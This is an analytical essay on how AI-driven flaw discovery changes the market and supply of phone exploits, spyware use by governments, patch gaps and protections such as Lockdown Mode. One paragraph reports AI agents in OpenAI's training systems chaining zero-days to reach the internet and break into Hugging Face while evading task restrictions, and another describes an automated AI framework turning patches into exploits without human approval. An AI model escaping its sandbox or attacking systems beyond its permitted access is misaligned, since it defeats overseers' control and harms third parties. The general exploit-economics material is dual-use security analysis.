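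Exploit prices are the main evidence on the other side. Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that if AI had made valuable flaws plentiful, brokers would no longer pay $7 million to $9 million for a phone exploit. He thinks flaws that public models can find for anyone lose their value, while flaws that only a few people can find become more valuable. His company, Aisle, sells a tool meant to find the second kind, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

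The prices are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from public lists that brokers may leave unchanged for years. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's head, Sergey Zelenyuk, once said competitors were probably paying more than their lists showed. Those brokers could also be paying less now. Crowdfense's offers for iPhone and Android exploits were the same in spring 2026 as in 2024, which might reflect a steady market or a list that had not been updated. The unchanged prices do suggest that AI had not flooded the market with phone exploits by that spring, but that was too early for the newest models to have had much effect.

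It is also unclear whether AI helps weaker vendors catch up with stronger ones. Ellis argues that experts gain the most from AI on the best-protected phones, because they know where to look and can quickly dismiss a model's plausible but wrong ideas. He cites a 2025 US government contest for systems that find and fix flaws automatically, in which teams of elite researchers took the top three places. However, the contest predates models that can test their own ideas, which leave fewer wrong ones for an expert to dismiss. At Anthropic, engineers with no security training obtained a working exploit overnight, though not for a phone.

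Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the exploit research company Margin Research, writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) that sellers will have to produce and deliver exploits quickly, using a lot of automation, because others may soon find the same flaws. She doubts that a lone hacker can still make a living from one perfect exploit. If she is right, a mid-sized company with a few good engineers and an efficient system could overtake a famous one that relies on individual talent. A very small vendor might find it harder to stay in business.

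### Would new vendors and government teams appear?

Companies entered this market before AI despite the cost of exploits. By September 2024, Roberts and colleagues had traced connections between 435 entities in 42 countries, including vendors, investors and individuals. New firms could buy exploits, resell another company's product or offer a less ambitious one. Cheaper discovery might let more of them develop their own exploits.

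Besides money, a sale requires trust between the vendor and the government. Dowd said his former company accepted new customers only if existing customers it trusted had introduced them, and that even a close ally of the United States had to convince the company that it would use the tools securely. A new vendor with an AI-built exploit chain would still have to persuade a government to trust it with secret operations. A government that good vendors refuse to supply has a reason to develop its own exploits.

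To carry out attacks, a government would need not only access to an AI model but also the ability to test exploits on many kinds of phones, run servers that investigators could not trace back to it, and keep up with every software update. Uzbekistan's security service might have learned from an AI model not to test its spyware against Kaspersky's antivirus software, but it could still have ignored the advice.

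Governments that already have some engineers and working spyware are better placed to benefit. With a cheap exploit chain, whoever now installs NoviSpy by hand in Serbia could infect phones remotely without paying a company like NSO. That would be a large change for activists, who now at least know when the police have taken their phones. Nobody has reported a switch like this, in Serbia or elsewhere, but it seems the most plausible way for cheaper discovery to give a government a new capability rather than make an existing one cheaper.

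### Would sanctions matter less?

An example with invented numbers illustrates the Atlantic Council's point about sanctions. Suppose a vendor earns $24 million a year and spends $10 million on exploits and $10 million on everything else. If sanctions reduce its income by a third, to $16 million, it loses $4 million a year. If AI then halves its spending on exploits, its costs fall to $15 million and it makes a profit again. But if phone makers also take half as long to fix the flaws it uses, the vendor needs twice as many exploits, and its costs return to $20 million.

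Sanctions had limits before AI made any difference. Intellexa continued to sell Predator, and NSO's customers found other suppliers. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, Zelenyuk and several associates, including firms in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. Measures like these make it harder to sell exploits across borders, but AI could let governments avoid suppliers altogether. The sanctions don't restrict a state agency that finds its own flaws with a model running on its own computers.

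### More countries or more agencies?

Around half of the world's states already have some commercial spyware, so the number of countries that can hack phones may not rise much further. Cheaper attacks could instead spread within those countries to agencies such as provincial police forces, which usually can't justify the contracts worth tens of millions of dollars that a national intelligence service can.

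In China, hacking has already spread to local agencies. Ellis reports that i-Soon worked with 43 provincial and municipal security bureaus, which could afford a few tens of thousands of dollars per target. He also cites research by Winnona DeSombre Bernsen for the Atlantic Council, which found that the best Chinese hacking teams use a new exploit first and then pass it to less skilled teams, often after someone has detected it. In 2021 one Chinese group exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software before Microsoft knew about it, and several others began exploiting it within a day of the fix.

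Local agencies can use cheaper exploits than a foreign intelligence service needs, because their targets live nearby, many have older phones, and officers can seize a device if a remote attack fails. An exploit that works on only a third of phones would be of little use against a single exiled editor. But a provincial police force that wanted to read the messages of 30 protest organisers could expect to get into about ten of their phones with it, and those phones would also contain many of the other organisers' messages.

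## Could AI leave governments with fewer flaws to exploit?

A cheap exploit is useful to police only while the phones they want to enter still have the flaws it relies on. Phone makers search their own code with the same kinds of AI models that attackers use, and when they fix a flaw, exploits that depend on it stop working on every updated phone. In *Everything is about to "go dark"*, an August 2026 blog post, the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that phone makers will find so many flaws that American police and intelligence agencies will lose much of their ability to hack. The title refers to "going dark", the FBI's term for losing access to suspects' communications as encryption spread.

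### Green's argument

Green's history begins in 2010, when Apple began to encrypt the iPhone's storage with a key derived from the owner's passcode. A year later Apple added end-to-end encryption to iPhone messages. In 2014 James Comey, then the FBI's director, called for a "national conversation" about what companies could do, or be made to do, to keep communications readable for the police. By 2016 nearly a billion people had end-to-end encryption by default on WhatsApp. That year the FBI ordered Apple to help it get into an attacker's locked iPhone, and Apple refused. Then an outside company offered to hack the phone, so the FBI no longer needed Apple. According to Green, agencies kept asking for built-in access over the next decade, but with little urgency. If a case was important enough, they could buy an unlocking tool such as GrayKey or spyware such as Pegasus.

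This arrangement needs a steady supply of flaws. Apple and Google fixed flaws as soon as they learned of them, but people looking for flaws to exploit kept finding more. Green thinks AI will end that supply. Software makers are working through a backlog of flaws, some of them decades old, and rebuilding their development systems so that a model checks new code before any person sees it. He doubts that they will find every flaw, but he expects that only a limited number are useful to attackers. He thinks the most important software will probably "run out of remotely-exploitable bugs" by about August 2028.

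Green worries about the last step of the argument, in which governments that can no longer hack will press companies to build access into their products. He gives experts some credit for the lull in this pressure after 2016, but suspects that agencies mostly stopped pushing because they could buy what they needed. A country that got its way would weaken its own systems, and foreign adversaries would look for ways to use the same access. Green admits he has no idea what to do about this.

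Green's forecast covers only remote attacks on well-maintained devices and software, so it leaves out stolen login codes and phones that police unlock with the owner's face. He writes about American agencies, but the argument applies to any government that buys spyware. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, points out that agencies relying on commercial hacking tools would be competing with AI systems that remove the flaws those tools exploit. The Atlantic Council predicted in May that AI would spread spyware to more governments, but it assumed that attackers would keep finding flaws they could use, and Green expects that to stop.

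### Did hacking take the pressure off?

In Preneel's summary, police argue for access on the grounds that their job is to protect society, they have always been able to get information with a warrant, and technology should not change that. Lawful hacking meets much of this demand without weakening the security of everyone's phone. Each attack costs money and risks exposing an exploit, so police have a reason to save hacking for serious cases.

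It is less clear how much access the police need. Preneel notes that the supporting data are limited. The FBI said it could not unlock about 7,800 phones in 2017, but the Washington Post reported the following year that the true number was far lower. Police have also had large successes against encrypted networks that catered to criminals, including EncroChat in 2020, Sky ECC in 2021 and Exclu in 2023. A small company selling phones to drug traffickers is unlikely to fix flaws as quickly as Apple does, so police might still be able to break into such networks for years after losing remote access to ordinary iPhones.

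Green's history fits the United States better than other countries. *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, a paper whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "encryption"*, reports that governments around the world have proposed limits on end-to-end encryption, and that some have passed them. They did this while spyware was on sale and flaws were plentiful. Green makes an exception for Britain, where he thinks the push for access turned into something worse. The ability to hack therefore cannot have been the only thing holding governments back. But governments that wanted built-in access even when they could hack would be unlikely to lose interest once they couldn't, so this weakness in the first step of Green's argument makes the last step more plausible.

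### Six flaws or six thousand

Whether software makers can find and fix every flaw depends on how many there are. Security researchers have long argued over whether flaws are sparse or dense, and an article in Lawfare calls this the most important unknown about AI and security. Fixing one flaw removes about a sixth of the problem in a program that has six, but in a program that has 6,000 it makes no practical difference and wastes time and money.

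How long a government can exploit a flaw it keeps secret depends on the same numbers. Suppose a phone maker fixes 50 flaws a year, and each flaw is equally likely to be among them. If the phone has 100 flaws, a secret one has a 50% chance of going unfixed that year. If it has 10,000, the chance is 99.5%. In practice, makers and attackers both look first at the code that handles outside content, so they are more likely to find the same flaws than if they searched at random.

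Mozilla's experience shows that even a heavily tested browser had hundreds of flaws. That fits both views, because a model's first search of old code would find many flaws whether almost none or a nearly endless supply remained afterwards. A better test would be whether makers find fewer flaws when they search the same code again with a model at least as good. Apple's October updates still fixed 286 flaws across iOS and macOS, but some of those may have been in new code.

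Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, estimates that there are about 20 unreported flaws for every reported one. At that ratio, fixing every reported flaw would remove only one in 21, and a chain of three flaws would still have about an 86% chance (20/21 cubed) of surviving. This is a serious objection to Green if makers depend on outside reports, but it matters less if they can find most of the other 20 themselves. In April, Mozilla's AI system did find far more flaws than outsiders reported.

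However, fixing one flaw is enough to break a chain, which supports Green's argument. If a maker fixed 40% of its phone's flaws in a year, a chain that uses three of them would have about a 22% chance of still working (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Makers could therefore break most existing chains long before they ran out of flaws to fix. Attackers would then have to find substitutes among the remaining 60%.

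Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that AI will never find every flaw. It can find the easy ones without knowing what a program is for, but the hard ones depend on who should be allowed to do what, and no program or formal specification perfectly captures what people want. Modern programs also exchange data with other organisations' systems, and those organisations don't share their code, so nobody can check all the code involved.

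This objection is strongest for features such as Signal's linked devices, which worked as designed when attackers tricked people into using them. It is weaker for the image preview in a messaging app, because nobody wants a picture to take control of their phone. A model can recognise that as a flaw without knowing what the phone's owner wants. Many of the flaws in a zero-click chain are probably of this kind.

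Software makers can also remove flaws without finding them one by one. The Lawfare article says the density of flaws may stop mattering if AI tools start to neutralise whole classes of them. Mozilla had already done something like this by hand when it redesigned the part of Firefox that had allowed a series of sandbox escapes, and the new design blocked the model's later attempts.

But programmers keep adding code, and with AI they add it faster. If each year's new features bring as many exploitable flaws as makers remove, the supply never runs out. The deepest layers of a phone's software change more slowly than its apps, so makers have a better chance of removing every exploitable flaw from them. Green answers that a model will check new code before release. That would leave attackers with the flaws the check missed, and finding those would take a better model, more computing power or an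 idea the maker hadn't tried.

Outside phones, there is little sign yet that exploitable flaws are becoming scarce. In another post, Green describes how AI agents inside OpenAI's training and evaluation systems searched for a way onto the open internet this spring. By late May they had found a chain of zero-days in Artifactory, a program that manages software packages. They later used two more zero-days to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents found these flaws while trying to get around restrictions on a different task.

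### Finding the same flaw twice

A government that keeps a flaw secret loses it when someone else finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery, and the maker fixes it. AI should make rediscovery more common. According to an article from IT Brief New Zealand, a secret flaw is valuable because few people know about it, and its useful life gets shorter if many researchers, companies and attackers can use AI to search large amounts of code quickly.

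In October 2026, for example, several people using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model found a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The flaw could let an attacker take control of the computer running a site. The plan was to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw. On a Friday, one of the original researchers told Dan Lorenc, whose team distributes its own builds of PHP, that something was coming. The team found the flaw independently that night. The secrecy later broke down more than six hours early, and Lorenc apologised to PHP's maintainers for the stress he caused by shipping fixed builds ahead of schedule.

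*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar case reported by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy. He knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about, but he could get his AI agents to find it and could have exploited it well before the public fix. The programmer Simon Willison commented that open-source projects would need new ways of handling flaws, because keeping them quiet until a fix is ready no longer looks safe.

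In both cases the finders had a hint about which program to search and roughly what to look for, which saves a model most of the work. Apple gets no such hint about a flaw that a spyware vendor has never used, so these cases do not show how often Apple would find one by chance.

Once the vendor uses the flaw, though, the attack may leave a clue to it, even if investigators never recover the exploit. If a damaged log showed which part of the browser the attackers had come through, a model might be able to find the flaw from that. Until now, attackers who kept the exploit from investigators could hope to use it again. Hiding the exploit would help them much less if a model could reconstruct the flaw from a trace of the attack.

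Rediscovery should also be more likely when both sides use the same model. If a government finds an iPhone flaw with a model that Apple can also run, Apple has a fair chance of finding it too. A government would do better with a model that Apple did not have, but this advantage might not last. Green says the United States temporarily blocked the export of Anthropic's Mythos and restricted it to American agencies and trusted companies. He thinks this was mostly pointless, because OpenAI and the Chinese open-weight developers Z.ai and Moonshot soon showed that no single laboratory was likely to have a monopoly on finding flaws.

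### What shorter lives would cost

A simple calculation shows how rediscovery and falling prices work against each other. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put the average life of a secretly held flaw at 6.9 years. A government that wants to keep a chain of three flaws working would then need to replace a flaw every 2.3 years or so:

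3 flaws ÷ 6.9 years ≈ 0.43 replacements a year

If AI makes rediscovery and repair five times faster, a flaw lasts 1.38 years on average and the government needs 2.17 replacements a year. If AI also halves the cost of each replacement, keeping access costs 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as much per year as before.

The 6.9 years cancels out, so the same result would follow if flaws had lasted two years or ten. Only the two changes matter:

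change in the cost of access = how many times faster flaws die × new replacement cost as a share of the old

Governments lose when flaws die faster than replacements get cheaper. A modest change in the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Flaws die | A replacement costs | Keeping access costs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times faster | Half as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 5 times faster | A fifth as much | The same |
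| 5 times faster | A tenth as much | Half as much |
| Twice as fast | A fifth as much | 40% as much |

The evidence does not yet show which row is closest to the truth. The cost of a partial Firefox exploit seems to have fallen at least ninefold within months. But a phone exploit chain also has to be tested, delivered and kept hidden, and those costs have probably fallen much less. Nobody has published a recent figure for how long a secret phone flaw lasts.

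The calculation also assumes that a replacement is always available. If finding one takes two months, then with the old lifetimes the chain works for about 28 months at a time and fails for two, leaving the government without access about 7% of the time. With the new lifetimes, the chain works for five and a half months between gaps, and that share rises to about 27%. The government could avoid these gaps by keeping spare exploits, but those expire too.

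The two changes are also linked, because when makers remove the easy flaws, the remaining ones take longer to find. The price of a replacement could therefore rise even as models improve. If Green is right, flaws become harder to find so quickly that eventually no realistic budget is enough. If flaws are dense, there will always be another that is about as hard to find, and the cost of finding it should keep falling as models improve.

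A flaw in regular use is probably found and fixed sooner than one kept unused, because each attack gives someone another chance to detect it. Google attributes at least 15 zero-days since 2021 to Intellexa, or about three a year. If the company had nine flaws in use at any time, enough for three separate chains of three, each would have lasted about three years. Nine is a guess, but Intellexa seems to have been replacing exploits much faster than the example's 0.43 a year, even before AI could have had much effect.

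### The queue for repairs

The example treats rediscovery and repair as one step, but a secret flaw can still be exploited after the software's maker finds it. Engineers have to reproduce the problem, work out its cause, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and include it in an update, which people must then install. If a company receives 300 valid reports a month and can release 200 fixes, its backlog grows by 100 a month. A model that found more flaws would add to that backlog without getting them fixed any sooner.

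In a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in August 2026, Renee Dudley and Doris Burke describe a mid-May meeting at Microsoft about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for its Mythos Preview model. One slide showed that in April the model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. It found even more in the first half of May. A manager said that the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, and that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

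Those 231 bugs, from one product in one month, outnumber the 206 flaws that Microsoft fixed in its entire June update. But its July update fixed 622, so a rich company can evidently speed up its repairs quickly, at least for a while. The totals do not show whether Microsoft was catching up, because the model may have been finding new flaws just as fast.

Melissa Hathaway, in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), blames the backlog of software flaws partly on decades of "technical debt" in an industry that put rapid release ahead of secure design. If that is the main cause, companies can eventually clear the backlog, provided they don't keep adding new flaws at the same rate.

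Companies may also need to change how they handle flaws. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* says that the traditional process, in which people find, disclose and patch flaws one step at a time over weeks and months, is "fundamentally broken". It cites a joint appeal in June 2026, in which the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged executives to respond to AI in months, not years. Britain's agency, the NCSC, is part of GCHQ, which also looks for unfixed flaws to exploit.

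Phone and messenger makers have a better record than Microsoft. Signal fixed its two AI-found flaws within three days, and Mozilla, a much smaller organisation than Apple or Google, fixed 423 flaws in a month. But phone makers also depend on other people's code. Apps often use open-source libraries to process pictures and video, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects. By late May, Anthropic's model had flagged about 23,000 possible flaws in such projects, but people had checked only a small share of them and reported them to the maintainers. If a flaw in a phone comes from one of these libraries, the phone maker must fix it alone or wait for the project to fix it.

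A long queue also makes the order of repairs important. Makers start with the flaws they rate most serious, but an attacker may need one that looks minor on its own, such as a flaw that reveals where the system's core sits in memory. Police with a seized phone could also exploit low-priority flaws in the code that handles accessories, even after makers have closed off most remote attacks.

### A rise before the fall

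In March 2026 the security executives Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos told CyberScoop that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, that attackers were building exploits more quickly, and that most organisations were unprepared (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). The two bad years they predicted would end only about five months before Green's deadline for remotely exploitable flaws to run out.

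The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the executives were talking about organisations in general, most of which repair their systems slowly, while Green was talking about the best-maintained products. An up-to-date iPhone could become very hard to attack while an ordinary company's servers still had many exploitable flaws.

Katie Moussouris also expects the pressure to grow. She wrote that the surge was spreading well beyond the organisations that saw it first, and that figures from Project Glasswing suggested it was only beginning. Her company, Luta Security, sells help with handling reports of flaws, so she has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but Microsoft's monthly totals over the summer support her view.

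In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Bruce Schneier wrote that AI's ability to find and exploit flaws had increased dramatically within months, and that governments and criminals were already using it in attacks. He also expects security to improve in the long term, a view close to Green's. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), the Firefox flaws Mozilla has fixed "will never again be available to attackers", and routine AI repair will eventually make software much more secure.

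By October, some specialists were more pessimistic about the near future than any of them. Mowshowitz describes a small conference where many people predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within six to 12 months. Some worried that people might have to assume that any connected phone was already under an attacker's control. These predictions were conference talk and weren't backed by measurements. The increase in exploited zero-days that Google has recorded so far is much more modest. It fits the forecast of a rise but doesn't show whether a fall will follow.

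Even if Green is right, at-risk users could face more attacks during this period, because governments have less reason to hold back exploits they expect to lose soon. In the worked example, a chain of three flaws used to last about 2.3 years before a fix broke it, so a government had good reason to save it for its most important targets. If the chain will probably stop working within six months anyway, the government gives up much less by using it freely.

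## Do the fixes reach the people at risk in time?

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that a patch is public as soon as it comes out, but "it only protects you once you've installed it" (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). The patch gap may last a day on an iPhone that updates overnight, but it never closes on a phone its maker no longer supports.

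### From a fix to an attack

Suppose a phone maker fixes the flaw in the picture-preview code that the reporter's phone uses. It releases an update, usually with a short notice naming the part of the software it fixed. Attackers compare the old and new versions. Almost all the code is the same, so the few differences point to the flaw. The attackers write an exploit, test it on a phone that still has the old version, and look for targets who haven't updated.

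Android phones often wait longer for a fix. Google or a chip maker writes it, but the phone's manufacturer has to build it into an update for each model, and a mobile carrier may decide when the update goes out. Attackers can study the fix while users wait for it.

If attackers learn of a flaw from its fix, a phone is exposed from the day they have a working exploit until the day its owner installs the update:

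days exposed = days until the owner installs the fix − days until attackers have an exploit

AI can shrink the last number. Suppose building the exploit used to take 30 days and now takes one:

| Owner installs the fix after | Days exposed before | Days exposed now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0 | 9 |
| 60 days | 30 | 59 |
| 300 days | 270 | 299 |

Someone who updates after ten days used to be safe from such attacks and no longer is. Little changes for someone who waits 300 days, because they were already an easy target. Faster exploits therefore make the most difference to fairly careful people.

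### How much AI has sped this up

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully automated system against real targets. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had found one, which it calls exploit_agent. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the system used several AI models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it without human approval.

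The same server held data stolen from victims, which suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The code contained comments in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Breaking into a news organisation's website could expose some of its data, but it would not give the attackers access to its reporters' phones.

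Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch narrows the search to a limited amount of code. In August, after two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers were disclosed, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, attackers who had probably also used models began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations.

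However, many AI-written exploits are useless. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October fixes for two PHP flaws, but Otto reports that most did not work. Automated attacks also leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, measures how long after a fix attackers first exploit a flaw. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that the average has fallen to minus seven days, so exploitation begins on average a week before the fix exists. A few very early exploits can produce this average even if attackers exploit most flaws after the fix. For example, if they exploited four flaws five days after the fix and a fifth flaw 55 days before it, the average would also be minus seven. The figure comes from a yearly report that mainly covers 2025, so it provides little evidence about the models released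 since.

Faster updates cannot protect people before a fix is released, and zero-days may be becoming more common. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year, though one month is too little to establish a trend.

All of this evidence is about web applications and companies' systems, mostly servers. These systems suit automated attacks because their code is often public, anyone on the internet can reach them, and a single flaw may be enough. The same method might work on phones, because AI models can also search compiled programs for flaws, but there is no public case of attackers using AI to turn a phone update into a working attack. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cited "evidence of artificial intelligence-assisted design" in the DarkSword kit, but Google's technical analysis reported no such evidence for the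 exploits themselves.

### Attacks with old exploits

Attackers who target phones have not needed to be fast. On 4 November the security company Sekoia published *Poisoned Source* (2026), an investigation of a hacking campaign. Sekoia attributes the campaign with moderate to high confidence to APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers had compromised or copied well-known websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria, including sites belonging to European political parties. For a week from 27 August they also controlled the visitor-tracking code that thousands of websites load from Plerdy, a Ukrainian company.

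The anoni.net community's *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) describes a script that identified each visitor's phone model and software. The server then sent a matching exploit chain if it had one. It had two chains for iPhones and one for Chrome on Android. Victims did not have to click on anything once the page had loaded.

Sekoia says every flaw already had a fix. When the attackers took over Plerdy's code, the most recent iPhone fix was about six months old, the Chrome fix about five months, and the fix for a Qualcomm graphics driver about a year. The oldest iPhones may be an exception. The anoni.net community checked three of Apple's security notices for iOS 16.7 and found no mention of one of the two flaws that the attackers used against it. Some people with old iPhones may therefore have installed every update and still had that flaw, though the chain may not have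 worked without the other.

The attack copied data and left nothing installed, so updating the phone the next day would not have undone the damage. On Android it took Chrome data and wi-fi passwords. On iPhones it took either the phone's full contents or just cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to websites. Sekoia thinks the attackers may have used the cookies to get into webmail.

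### Who is left with an unfixed phone?

Apple supports its phones for a long time. On 26 October 2026 it released iOS 27.2 for the iPhone 11 and later, and a security update for the iPhone XS and XR, which went on sale in 2018. The main problem on iPhones is that owners don't always install available updates. In March Apple began sending people with outdated software notifications about attacks that could affect their version, according to heise's *Apple*.

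Some owners had a reason to hesitate before updating, because Apple normally expected anyone whose phone could run the newest system to install it to get security fixes. DarkSword attacked phones running iOS 18. WASOC's *Apple Active Exploit Chain DarkSword* (2026), an alert from Western Australia's government security centre, lists iOS 18 fixes for five of the six flaws it used, but only iOS 26.3 for the other. On 1 April Apple relented and offered an iOS 18 security update to every phone that could run iOS 18, including those able to run iOS 26.

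Support for Android phones depends much more on the price. Google promises seven years of updates for its Pixel phones, starting with the Pixel 8, and Samsung has promised the same for its most expensive models since 2024. Cheaper phones usually get fewer years, often counted from the model's launch, so someone who buys a two-year-old model with four years of support has two left. In India and much of Africa, where most people use Android and many cannot afford a flagship phone, these shorter support periods affect far more of the people whom governments target.

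People whose phones don't get system updates can still update Chrome through Google's app store. A person whose phone never received the Qualcomm fix could have blocked Sekoia's Android chain this way, because the chain started with a flaw in the browser. Chrome updates are available only while Chrome still supports the phone's version of Android, and they don't stop attacks that enter through another part of the system.

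Rob Joyce, who once led the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, doubted that finding more flaws would be enough, because "we suck at patching". He said in TechCentral.ie's *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025) that Google and other big companies could fix flaws quickly, but that much technology is unsupported or has nobody to install the patch. He was talking about technology in general, but his point also applies to cheap phones that manufacturers no longer update.

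Updating can also make it harder to find out whether a phone is infected. In October 2025 the phone security company iVerify reported that iOS 26 overwrites, at each restart, a log in which investigators had found traces of Pegasus and Predator. An activist who installs the update for protection may therefore lose evidence of an earlier infection. For the same reason, the digital rights group Access Now advises at-risk users not to erase a suspect phone, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware*.

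Police can keep a seized phone off the internet so that it cannot install updates. If they can't unlock it, they can hold it until someone publishes a fix for a useful flaw, then build or buy an exploit for that flaw. If AI makes such exploits cheap, waiting becomes a better strategy for police, and the phone maker's fix comes too late for the phone's owner.

### Protections that don't depend on knowing the flaw

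Some protections block a whole type of attack, whether it uses a zero-day or an n-day, so their value does not depend on who finds flaws faster.

| Protection | Where it works | What it blocks | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | iPhones with iOS 16 or later, and recent iPads and Macs | Most message attachments, link previews, some web features and calls from strangers | Some websites and sharing features stop working |
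| Memory Integrity Enforcement | iPhone 17 and later models | Many attacks that misuse the phone's memory | A new phone |
| Advanced Protection | Android 16 and later | Apps from unknown sources, insecure 2G networks and some browser features | Less choice of apps, and some slower websites |
| Strict Account Settings | WhatsApp | Attachments from strangers and link previews; silences unknown callers | Strangers find it harder to make contact |
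| Memory-safe languages | Any software written in them | Many memory errors, before the software ships | Nothing directly, but developers must rewrite code |

Lockdown Mode has the best record against spyware. Apple told TechCrunch in March 2026 that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device with the setting turned on. Amnesty's Donncha Ó Cearbhaill said his lab had seen no evidence of one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. Citizen Lab has recorded cases of Lockdown Mode blocking Pegasus and Predator, according to Particle.news' *Apple Says No Devices in Lockdown Mode Have Been Hacked*.

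The blocked attacks are better evidence that Lockdown Mode works than the absence of known infections is. Few people use Lockdown Mode, labs examine only some of their phones, and spyware can remove its traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that two of the programs installed through DarkSword deleted crash reports, which investigators often use. The Coruna kit stops when it detects Lockdown Mode, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that its exploits would have failed. Its developers may have wanted to avoid using the exploits on security-conscious people who were more likely to have their phones checked.

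On 3 November 2026 a research team called Calif posted a video in which it appeared to break into an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, reports that the attack used a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files with nearby devices, and that the phone was still compromised after an update to iOS 27.2. By 8 November Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not publicly responded. The anoni.net article also passes on a warning that such videos are now easy to fake.

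If the video is genuine, Lockdown Mode can be beaten, but the method would be awkward for a foreign government because someone had to accept the file on the phone, and AirDrop generally requires the sender to be nearby. The method would better suit a police officer who had the unlocked phone for a few minutes. The compromise also survived an update, which is more worrying because people often assume that updating a phone removes any existing compromise.

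Many exploits make a program read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use. Memory Integrity Enforcement works in the background to stop this. The phone's chip gives each piece of memory a secret tag, and a program needs the matching tag to use that piece. If an exploit makes the program try to use memory with a different tag, the phone stops the program. The protection does nothing against a stolen login code or a mistake in the rules about who may do what.

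Apple tested the protection by trying to adapt exploit chains from recent years, and said it could not get any of them to work. Apple was testing its own product, but public cases provide little evidence to check its result against, because Coruna, DarkSword and the chains Sekoia found all targeted versions of iOS older than any the iPhone 17 has run. Calif's phone was newer still and presumably has the protection, so a confirmed attack on that phone would be the first important evidence that someone can get around the protection.

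Android's Advanced Protection combines many settings under one switch. On supported phones, it also limits the charging port to power while the phone is locked, and restarts a phone that has stayed locked for three days. Both measures could make it harder for police to extract data. Its ban on apps from unknown sources would block many counterfeit messengers, but also the version of Signal on Signal's own website. Advanced Protection requires Android 16, which Google counted on only about 7.5% of Android devices in December 2025. That share has surely grown since, but people with the oldest phones cannot turn the protection on. No public case appears to show whether it stops commercial spyware.

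In January 2026, WhatsApp introduced its strict settings, which reduce what a stranger can make the app process. Several past attacks got in that way. The restrictions can get in the way of journalists' work, because a new source is usually a stranger with a document to send. The settings also protect only WhatsApp, so they would not have helped the Al Jazeera journalists whose attackers used online advertisements, a method that Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Zero-click spyware uses ads to target reporters* calls "extremely unusual". No public evidence yet shows how the settings perform against spyware.

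Memory-safe programming languages prevent many of these errors from getting into software. If a program asks for the fourth byte of a three-byte message, older languages such as C may let it read whatever comes next in memory. Rust, a newer language, can return a result showing that there is no fourth byte. *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) cites estimates that such languages could prevent 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities in products written in older ones. Cable, a former adviser to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that the protection lasts because a better AI model doesn't weaken the language's guarantees.

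Android's record offers some support for this. Memory errors fell from 76% of its reported serious vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022, as Google wrote more of its new code in safer languages. Google warned that the change in languages might not be the only cause. WhatsApp said in January 2026 that it had rewritten in Rust a library that checks incoming media files. That library is similar to the kind of code at fault in the reporter's picture preview. Rust still lets programmers switch off some checks, and it would not have prevented the faulty login exception behind the first zero-day that Google thinks criminals built with AI.

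Neither a change of programming language nor stricter settings would have stopped most of the phishing attacks on Signal users. But Lockdown Mode is free on recent iPhones and has a good record, and Citizen Lab urges anyone who may be a target to turn it on. Android owners have less evidence that their phones' stricter settings work.

### Who checks the phones?

A hacked journalist often gets help first from a charity. Access Now runs a 24-hour helpline, groups like SHARE Foundation work with people in their own countries, and a few specialised labs, including Amnesty's and Citizen Lab's, confirm the difficult cases. These groups can investigate an attack, and they can also help the target update their phone, turn on protective settings and secure their online accounts.

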